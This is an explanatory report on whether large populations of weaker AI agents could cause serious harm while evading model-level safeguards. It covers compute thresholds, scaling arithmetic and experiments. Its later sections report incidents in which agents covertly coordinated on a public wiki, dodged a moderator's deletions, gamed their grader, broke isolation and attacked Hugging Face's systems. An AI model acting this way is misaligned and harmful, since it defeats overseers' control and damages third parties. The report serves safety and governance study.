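# Gaps in Frontier AI Safeguards: Risks from Large Populations of Weaker Agents

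## What are frontier safeguards, and what are populations of sub-frontier agents?

An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps toward a goal. It might open a web page, write and run some code, and use the result to choose its next step. Governments and companies have built most of their protections against catastrophic AI risk around the models that cost the most to train or score highest on tests. Frontier safeguards are the rules and tests that apply to a model because it is in this group. But software is easy to copy, and a model well short of the best can be run as many thousands of agents. Whether that many agents could cause serious harm without triggering any frontier safeguard is disputed, and the answer depends on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

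### Models, instances, operators and populations

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Suppose 5,000 people and firms download a small open-weight model and together run 100,000 copies of it as agents. One developer trained the model once, and every copy is the same model. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task, its own record of what it has done so far and its own access to tools. The 5,000 people and firms who run the copies and set their tasks are the operators. They run an average of 20 instances each, but that average could be very misleading, since one operator might run 60,000 of them.

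The agent population is all the instances whose combined effects are being considered. It contains 100,000 agents if the concern is the load on a public service, and 60,000 if the concern is the largest operator's intentions. The developer may not know who any of these operators are. The agents' abilities also vary, because each operator chooses a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work with other agents.

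A sub-frontier agent runs on a model that is clearly less capable than the best of its time, and usually below the compute levels at which legal duties begin. What counts as sub-frontier changes quickly as the frontier advances. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of capability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. The term therefore covers both a 4-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop and a model that would have been near the top of the field in the spring, so an argument that works for the stronger model may fail for the smaller one.

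### The safeguards and why they attach to the model

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a training run places legal duties on the developer. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 of 2025 set it at 10²⁶. The duties typically include assessing risks, keeping a safety plan and reporting serious incidents.

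A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in software. Testers usually run it before release, and the developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model and what protections it needs.

Under per-model licensing, a regulator would have to approve each covered model before anyone released or used it. For frontier models this remains mostly a proposal.

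*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "model-level governance" to mean measures that depend on a model's capability profile. According to the paper, this approach assumes that the profile depends mainly on the compute and data used in training. The assumption was reasonable because performance rose fairly regularly with training compute, so a regulator who knew the compute could roughly estimate the model's capability. Frontier runs cost so much that only a few companies could attempt them, and a run that fills a large data centre for months is hard to hide. The period before release was also a convenient time to intervene, because the developer still held the only copy.

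These conditions weaken for smaller models. Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various compute thresholds. It cautioned that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its own count, so anyone who wanted to supervise small models individually would first have to find them.

### The gap argument

The claim that frontier safeguards miss something important rests on a short argument:

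1. The harm that agents running a given model can do grows with the number of instances.
2. Frontier safeguards do not measure the number of instances.
3. Therefore a population can be dangerous while every member of it passes.

The argument is incomplete as stated. Let h(n) be the harm that n instances of a model could do, and H the level that counts as catastrophic. Testing a single agent can show at most that h(1) is below H. Under Premise 1, h(n) rises with n, but it could keep rising without ever reaching H. The conclusion also requires that h(n) reach H at some n that one operator could afford, or that many operators could reach together. If harms add up, 100,000 instances reach H once each contributes a hundred-thousandth of it. But if every instance gets stuck at the same step of the task, the other 99,999 add almost no harm to what the first could do.

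For premise 1, the shape of the growth matters more than whether growth occurs. Goemans and colleagues give some evidence that inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same model by using more computation when it runs, can substitute for computation used in training. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers applied a technique for using more computation on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on a series of benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. These results concern better answers to set problems rather than thousands of separate agents acting in the world, so they support the premise only indirectly. The paper's discussion of "diffusion effects" is more relevant. It suggests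 that wide deployment could produce a collective capability that nobody could predict by studying the model alone, but it does not measure this effect.

The main objection is that the base model still limits what agents can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known successes of elaborate scaffolds, including Google's vulnerability-finding system Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available abilities improve, more actors can achieve dangerous outcomes, even if the upper limit stays the same. That seems right, but it concerns how many people could do harm with a sufficiently able model, and leaves open whether a large number of agents can make up for a lack of ability.

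Recombining the agents' work is also a problem. Phil Trammell argues, in a report on automated research listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Such a limit would constrain a long cyber operation in which each stage depends on the last, but would hardly affect a flood of fraudulent messages that don't depend on one another. Premise 1 is therefore likely to be true of only some harms. The most direct evidence on it comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the number of agents, and from records of real incidents.

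Premise 2 is easier to check because the evidence is in the wording of statutes, test protocols and licensing proposals. For compute thresholds, a rough calculation shows how much the computation used to run a population can exceed what was used to train its model. Suppose the small model in the example has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If each of the 100,000 instances processes 50 tokens a second, the population uses 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP every second and matches the training total in about 104 days. The legal duties depend on the training figure, which does not change as the population runs.

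The premise needs some qualification. Goemans and colleagues note that the European code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for monitoring after release, and developers do test models inside scaffolds. They also stress that much AI policy, such as export controls on chips, does not operate at the level of the model. Ordinary defences often respond to volume regardless of its source. For example, a bank's fraud limits apply to a thousand transfers whether a person, a script or an agent sent them. A population that passes every frontier safeguard may still trigger these defences. The conclusion therefore identifies a gap in frontier safeguards, which is dangerous only where the other defences are also weak.

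Several proposals would reveal or limit the number of instances. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud providers monitor computing use, giving agents unique identifiers, and running evaluations that test many agents together. Another option is to cap how fast an account or agent may act. Evidence about these measures affects the argument's conclusion more than its premises, because a gap is less serious if an easy measure would close it.

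### Three kinds of population

People who discuss "swarms" of agents often have different things in mind, and evidence about one can be worth little for another.

A frontier swarm is a group of agents running on one of the best models available, usually under one operator and inside one scaffold. Frontier safeguards apply to the model in this case, but it is uncertain whether a test of one agent predicts what the group can do. The scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025, which Goemans and colleagues cite as an instance of misuse, falls in this category. It is evidence that a good scaffold helps a bad actor who already has a strong model, but it is not much evidence of what the same actor could have done with a weak one.

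A single operator can use a population of weaker agents to carry out a plan, as with the operator who runs 60,000 of the 100,000 instances. Because these agents share a goal, they can divide a task or attempt it repeatedly, so the useful comparison is between the whole group and a single frontier agent. The operator is also a responsible party whom the authorities could in principle find and stop.

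An uncoordinated population has many operators and no common plan. The 5,000 operators in the example may all be well-meaning, and harm comes from the combined effect of their agents' actions or from the way the agents react to one another. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In a monoculture, a single model becomes dominant, so a subtle flaw in it would appear in all 100,000 instances at once. In a cascading failure, agents in interdependent systems such as financial markets trigger failures in one another. Neither requires much ability from any single agent, so tests of individual capability are least informative for this kind of population. Responsibility for the harm is also hardest to assign here, because no operator caused it alone.

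Outside observers can have difficulty telling a population under one operator from an uncoordinated one. One person can open 5,000 accounts and pose as 5,000 operators, which computer scientists call the Sybil problem. Conversely, agents that share a model may behave alike and look coordinated when nobody is coordinating them.

### How many agents could there be?

No direct count of the world's running agents seems to exist. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how many agents the hardware could support. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Over the same year, the chips' peak capacity for simple 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

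The two figures differ because running agents takes memory and communication between chips as well as fast arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) set out an index that covers all three. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, from the Russian technology site iXBT. The standard request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already in the chip's memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. This resembles how agents work, since they reread a task's whole history at each step and add a little to it. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that in August 2026 agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens to humans' 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.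 More than 85% of the agents' tokens were this kind of rereading. These figures cover only one platform, and so much rereading makes token totals a poor guide to how many agents are running.

The 4.6-fold figure (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. Most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only half of peak arithmetic. According to iXBT's summary, the index describes what hardware could do in principle and doesn't account for software maturity or the efficiency of particular models; in a check on the model Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips should bring a smaller improvement.

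The estimate does not separate frontier agents from weaker ones, because the same chips can run both, but the number of agents depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at once on the hardware that projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 would allow. They count an agent as one continuously running session, which is close to what an instance means here. With the most capable models, the hardware could run between 33 and 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's figures for the full report. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, it could run about 1.9 billion, or 11 to 58 times as many. These totals assume that all of the hardware runs agents, which it will not, and delays in building data centres could mean that they are reached later.

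Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, although the rest includes Google and Meta, which also train frontier models. For a single operator, price probably matters more than the world's total compute. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that rate held for agents, an operator who can afford 1,000 agents of a given ability today could afford about 13,000 in a year's time.

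## What can many weak agents do that one cannot?

A group of agents might do something that no member could do alone by attempting a task many times or by splitting it among members with different skills. A group can also cause harm without any new ability, by producing more messages, claims or orders than people and institutions can handle, or by having its members all fail at the same time because they share a flaw. Most experiments have measured whether groups solve harder problems, so they provide much more evidence about repetition and division of labour than about volume and shared flaws.

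### Repetition

Let p be the chance that one agent succeeds on one try. The try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent's chance of success on each try is p = 0.001, a single try will almost certainly fail. The probability that 10,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, so at least one success is 99.995% likely. About 3,000 tries are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. For any small p, reaching that 95% chance takes roughly 3/p tries.

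The result depends on the tries being independent, but copies of one model have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no copy can do the task, and a 10% chance that each try works 1% of the time. One try still has a 0.1% chance of success overall, but no number of tries can raise the chance above 10%.

| Number of tries | Chance of success if every try has an independent 0.1% chance | Chance of success if the task is 90% likely to be beyond every copy |
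|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.0% |

A success rate based on one try per task can't distinguish the two cases, and real tasks usually fall between them. An operator who points agents at many targets will get through the easy ones in the first few tries, so the remaining targets will be harder on average. If very hard targets are common, the share remaining after n tries falls only as a small power of n. With a power of 0.2, for example, halving that share takes 32 times as many tries.

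Repetition is also of little use unless someone can recognise a success. Ten thousand tries at p = 0.001 produce about ten good answers and 9,990 bad ones. A checker that passes every good answer and 1% of the bad ones would pass about 110, of which 100 are wrong. Some tasks need no separate check, since a guessed password either opens the account or doesn't. A design for a new toxin gives no such signal until someone makes and tests it. Failed tries also must not hinder later ones. A few wrong passwords may lock the account, and one clumsy intrusion can put the defender on guard against all later ones.

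Checking each step helps even more than checking only the final result. If a task has five steps and an agent gets each one right 10% of the time, a complete attempt without checks along the way succeeds once in 100,000 tries. If the agents can confirm each step before going on, they need about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Repetition therefore suits long tasks in which agents can check their progress, provided that at least one agent is capable of each step.

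### Division of labour

Agents with different skills can combine them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) bases a safety argument on this possibility. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper proposes that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but together cover the full range of tasks. An agent would pass each task to another agent with the right skill or tool, and the network would split up tasks that no single agent could handle.

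In one example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D can run code, so it analyses the trends, and Agent A writes the summary.

The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools, which weakens the example, because a single capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could write the same report. The hypothesis therefore depends on agents staying narrow, and Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason for this. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier prices fell sharply, specialised models might remain slightly cheaper. Demand would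 then support a large market of narrow agents, and much of the progress would come from better software for routing work among them.

How fast such a network grows would depend on how easy it is to connect agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make this easier by letting agents use common tools and exchange messages. According to Tomašev and colleagues, general ability could build up slowly as skills accumulate, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might also supply missing skills, for example by doing physical jobs the agents assign. A patchwork is hard to detect because no single release would mark the point at which general ability emerged. The paper offers no experiment, and its framework is meant for a future network of agents rather than today's.

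Experiments on smaller teams suggest which jobs would suit a patchwork. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported Google's tests of 180 agent configurations. Teams did much better than single agents on tasks that split into parallel parts and worse on tasks whose steps depend on one another. In financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and market data separately and then merge their results, the gains ranged from 57% to 81%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Each crafting action changes the materials available for the next, so the work is hard to divide.

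Fortune (2025) reported that in the Google study, a single agent was the better choice on sequential tasks whenever it could already succeed at least about 45% of the time. The researchers attributed this to coordination using up a limited token budget. An operator with a larger budget would be less affected, and very weak agents may fall below the 45% threshold. Even so, the Minecraft results are evidence against the idea that a group can handle any long plan simply by dividing it up.

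Good organisation helps cheaper models on some long tasks. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that assigns each agent a defined part of the job, sets conditions for accepting its work and tracks which parts depend on others. On LongCLI-Bench, a test of long programming tasks, the system raised the overall pass rate by 10 percentage points for MiniMax-M3, 12.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 for GPT-5.6-Luna. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but every model improved in both. With MiniMax-M3, the agents completed many more of the required changes but also modified protected files more often, which a malicious operator might not mind.

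Such an operator might not have to build the coordination software either. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in early 2026, was built to direct its own swarm of agents (Willison, 2026).

### Volume

Some harms need no more skill than a single agent already has. An agent that sends 200 personalised fraudulent messages a day and deceives one recipient in 10,000 would find a victim every 50 days on average. 100,000 such agents would send 20 million messages and find 2,000 victims a day, without any of them being more persuasive. The number of victims would eventually stop rising in proportion to the number of agents, because filters improve and people grow wary.

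Overloading an institution can do disproportionate damage. An office that can review 1,000 applications a day can keep up with 950, but at 1,100 its backlog grows by 100 every day that the rate continues. Genuine applicants then wait behind fake ones. The fake applications only need to be plausible enough to require a person's attention.

In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, the entrepreneur Julien Danjou describes running between five and twenty agents at once across his company, each of which returns within minutes for a decision. When he runs too many to keep track of, he forgets what an agent was doing and approves emails he hasn't properly read. One manager's experience is weak evidence about courts or public agencies, but the cause he identifies is general: adding an agent costs cents but doesn't increase the attention a reviewer has. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging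 multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, which people designed on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

Agents can overload a shared resource without intending harm. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that compete without coordination for a limited resource, such as bandwidth or charging points for electric cars. Groups of more sophisticated agents overloaded the resource more than groups of simple ones when it was scarce, but did better when it was plentiful. Whether sophistication helped depended on the ratio of capacity to population, so testing one agent's intelligence would not have reliably predicted the outcome.

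### Shared flaws

A large group can average out its members' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Suppose 101 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote is right about 98% of the time if they err independently, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they all make the same mistakes.

For numerical estimates there is a simple formula for the cases in between. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, averaging n of them is worth as much as averaging this many independent agents:

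n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million agents are worth no more than two independent ones.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) measured a related quantity, the number of "effective channels" of distinct information that a group provides. The paper's theory predicts that identical agents give highly correlated outputs, so performance soon levels off as more are added. In one set of tests, groups that voted on answers had between 1.2 and 1.5 effective channels, which is much less independent information than their size would suggest. The group with the fewest channels was right 81.3% of the time and the group with the most 87.5%. Accuracy did not rise evenly between them, since a group with about 1.35 channels did hardly better than the group with the fewest.

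Correlation matters for safety mainly because it lets many more agents fail at once. Suppose each of 100,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about 100 agents fail every day, and people can plan for that. If a single hidden flaw causes all the errors, all 100,000 agents fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures per day is the same, but in the second case no unaffected agents remain to take over the work, and copies of the same model checking that work may miss the error too.

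Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent could compound into unwanted results across a whole system. The clearest example of copies behaving alike comes from a second-hand account of a frontier model. The web summary *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key, and that 18 runs arrived at this strategy independently. Such unintended solutions made up 0.24% of answers from single agents and 0.87% from groups. According to the summary, Anthropic attributed the difference to agents sharing strategies. However, four independent chances at 0.24% would give about 0.96%, so repetition alone could explain most of it. The percentages also correspond to only about three and eleven answers out of 1,266.

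Similarity can help agents cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one base model may have fewer conflicting aims. But the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that groups whose members approach problems differently are more likely to make deep breakthroughs. They base this on research into human organisations and formal results about complex systems. If they are right, an operator who copies one weak model 10,000 times would get agents that coordinate easily but produce few new ideas.

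### Do more agents solve harder problems?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam argued that running agents in parallel adds much more speed than intelligence. He was responding to the idea that millions of AI researchers could improve AI quickly enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Models of that process make generous assumptions about how much adding researchers speeds up progress. By his account, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

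Naam describes several ways that adding agents could bring diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse still, with each tenfold increase in agents adding only the same fixed gain. In the least favourable case, even those gains shrink or stop. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. His comparison with real experiments covers up to 100 agents, his curves for a billion are extrapolations, and he says he would like more data.

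According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and that adding more agents brought much smaller gains. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when given more time.

Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern in more detail. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, five agents scored 85.4% and a single agent 84.3%, but the team needed only a fifth of the time. The team was no faster on the easiest questions and about three times as fast on the hardest. In a test of rebuilding computer programs from scratch, three agents reached a given score about 1.8 times as fast as one, though the single agent caught up near the end. The teams used more tokens in both tests.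 An orchestrator that sent out subagents and waited for all of them achieved the best BrowseComp score, 88.5%, so organising the agents differently did add some accuracy.

These results all come from frontier models. The tests on weaker models used smaller teams. *AgentFugue* (2026) ran one to eight copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, on 100 BrowseComp questions and let them share findings through a common hub. As the team grew, the average quality of individual answers rose quickly, then levelled off at about five agents. But the agents continued to follow different lines of search, and the team's combined answer improved substantially with size under every combination method tested. Each agent also made fewer searches in larger teams because it could use what the others had found.

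In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents work together in simulated physical environments, performance rose as the team grew from one agent, then levelled off and fell before the team reached five. The total number of steps was fixed, so larger teams had less room for wasted moves. Neither experiment shows what 10,000 weak agents would do, and results from teams this small are a poor basis for guessing.

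Studies comparing single agents with teams reach different results because they hold different things constant. In a Stanford study that gave both the same amount of computation, the single agent nearly always matched or beat several kinds of team, according to The Decoder. Teams gained an advantage when the researchers corrupted the input text, since a lone agent can lose track of what matters in a long, noisy document. Epoch AI cites a multi-agent research system from Anthropic, which beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, as evidence that parallel work helps on hard tasks. The equal-computation comparison matters most to a business that wants good value, but an operator who cannot get a better model may be willing to pay ten times as much for a small improvement.

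Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that when swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, share work, their speed of progress grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI. Human teams scale in much the same way. At those rates, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as much labour in total.

A group of agents can meet a deadline that a single, equally capable agent would miss. For example, a software company might be due to fix a security flaw in 48 hours, when one agent would need 400 hours to exploit it. If speed grows with the number of agents raised to the power 0.6, about 35 agents would finish in time, using roughly four times the total labour that one agent would need. The example assumes that one agent would eventually succeed, which may not be true of a weak model facing a hard target.

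Some evidence suggests that teams do more than save time. In September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley compared teams with individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, which fits the arithmetic of repetition with checkpoints. Understanding AI cautions that the finding may not hold beyond a few examples. Naam's conclusion is therefore reasonable given the thin evidence, but it is stronger for the hardest problems than for long ones made of manageable steps.

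### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, a large system of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

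The run used both repetition and division of labour. OpenAI asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an external force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI could recognise success because GPT-6 Astra could turn the finished argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, which took another 17 hours.

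The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours is roughly a century of work for one agent, so a single copy could not have done as much in any useful time. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

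But these were frontier agents, running on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI switched them to a further trained version during the run. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he would not give even 10% of the credit to the use of many agents. He also told an interviewer that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. The result shows that a very large group of agents can work together productively. However, without a comparison between 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, or between this model and a weaker one, it gives little reason to think that 10,000 weak agents could do anything similar.

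### Does the ability of the members limit the group?

Adding agents won't help a group complete a plan if the hardest step is beyond the base model's ability. At least one agent must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, ran into this problem when he had several agents do machine-learning research in parallel. According to Rhodes, in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, the agents ran experiments competently but chose them badly. One agent reported that a larger network gave better results, which was true only because of a confounding factor that a competent researcher would have controlled for. More agents would have produced more experiments with flaws like this.

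Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis can reply that dividing a task changes its hardest step. An agent that could never write a whole financial report may still extract one figure from one filing. Each agent then only needs to be capable of its own piece, and a good orchestrator can make the pieces small. This reply works for jobs like the report, but not for tasks that depend on a single difficult idea or on holding a long plan together. It also leaves much of the difficult work to the orchestrator. If only a frontier model can divide the work well, the group's most important member is a frontier model, and that model's safeguards apply to it.

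A different reply is that volume and shared flaws can create risks even if the group can do nothing that its members cannot. Each agent only needs to be able to write a believable message, or be reliable enough that people connect it to something important. Once a cheap model meets that minimum, a better one may add little, and in Johnson's study of scarce resources a better one made matters worse. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that limits on swarms matter much while the underlying models keep improving so fast. But that improvement also keeps lowering the cost of an agent that meets the minimum.

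However, high volume and shared flaws do not always lead to catastrophe. Large-scale fraud can cost a great deal of money without approaching that scale, and 100,000 agents that fail together while drafting advertisements do little damage. The harm from volume depends on how close the affected institutions already are to capacity, and the harm from a shared flaw depends on what people have allowed the agents to control.

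## What do incidents and experiments with groups of agents show?

Benchmarks test small teams of agents on tasks chosen in advance. In 2026, much larger groups interacted on public websites and inside a company's systems, and in two cases their developer had not intended them to. Researchers have also tested whether agents can copy themselves to new machines, which would let a population grow without an operator adding agents.

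### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the largest public example of an uncoordinated population. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and it soon listed about 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, and they counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not check whether an account belonged to an agent, so a person could post as one or register thousands with a short script. The number of running instances was therefore probably much smaller than the 1.5 million accounts.

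Most of the agents used OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a model of the owner's choice to email, files and other tools. An agent with access to those tools could do real damage by following an instruction in a post. In a 2026 study of OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, Manik and Wang searched 39,026 posts for wording that urges the reader to act, and found it in 18.4% of them. These posts were more likely than others to draw replies that warned against unsafe behaviour. That looks like norm enforcement, in which members of a group correct one another without a moderator. But the study measured only wording, so its results don't show whether any agent carried out an instruction or heeded a warning.

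There is less evidence of real coordination. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that interacting with one another hardly changed what Moltbook's agents wrote, and that no agent had a lasting influence over the rest. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents running on a schedule from accounts a person was steering. None of the viral episodes it traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Moltbook's agents had little reason to coordinate, since they had no common task and gained nothing from one another's success.

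### The DseWiki edits

OpenAI's agents began leaving messages on public websites in spring 2026 because sharing answers could save them time on timed web-research tasks. The best-documented site is DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers who reconstructed the activity published a dataset of 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, as TechSpot's *Researchers uncovered AI agents that hijacked a German wiki* reports. Other counts are as high as 18,000 posts. The number of agent instances is uncertain because an open wiki doesn't tie each name to one agent.

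*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first test edits on a related wiki page to 11 May and the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and began cleaning up what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. They worked out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies that the moderator would reach last. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

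Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that someone on OpenAI's network visited the wiki just before the activity ended, and concludes that the company knew about the activity. The public learned of the episode only on 4 September, when four outside researchers published their findings. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Sources told Reuters that some people inside the company had resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

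The agents' messages had been on public websites for more than three months by then. Outsiders recognised them only after they started looking for traces of AI agents online. Volunteers soon found more sites that such agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six further incidents later in September, the first it reported under its new disclosure framework.

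### The Hugging Face breach

A more damaging incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. Agents running on two of the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

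Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

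Agents were most likely to look for a way to cheat when mistakes in the test made their tasks impossible. These agents shared an interest in fooling the program that graded them. One set up a message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. Another became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work derived from its assignments. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that agents working alone could not have.

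Much of this effort was based on a shared mistake. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce answers that the grader would accept, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never built the check. The agents exchanged 70,000 messages, apparently without correcting the error, which fits the concern that similar agents tend to make the same mistakes.

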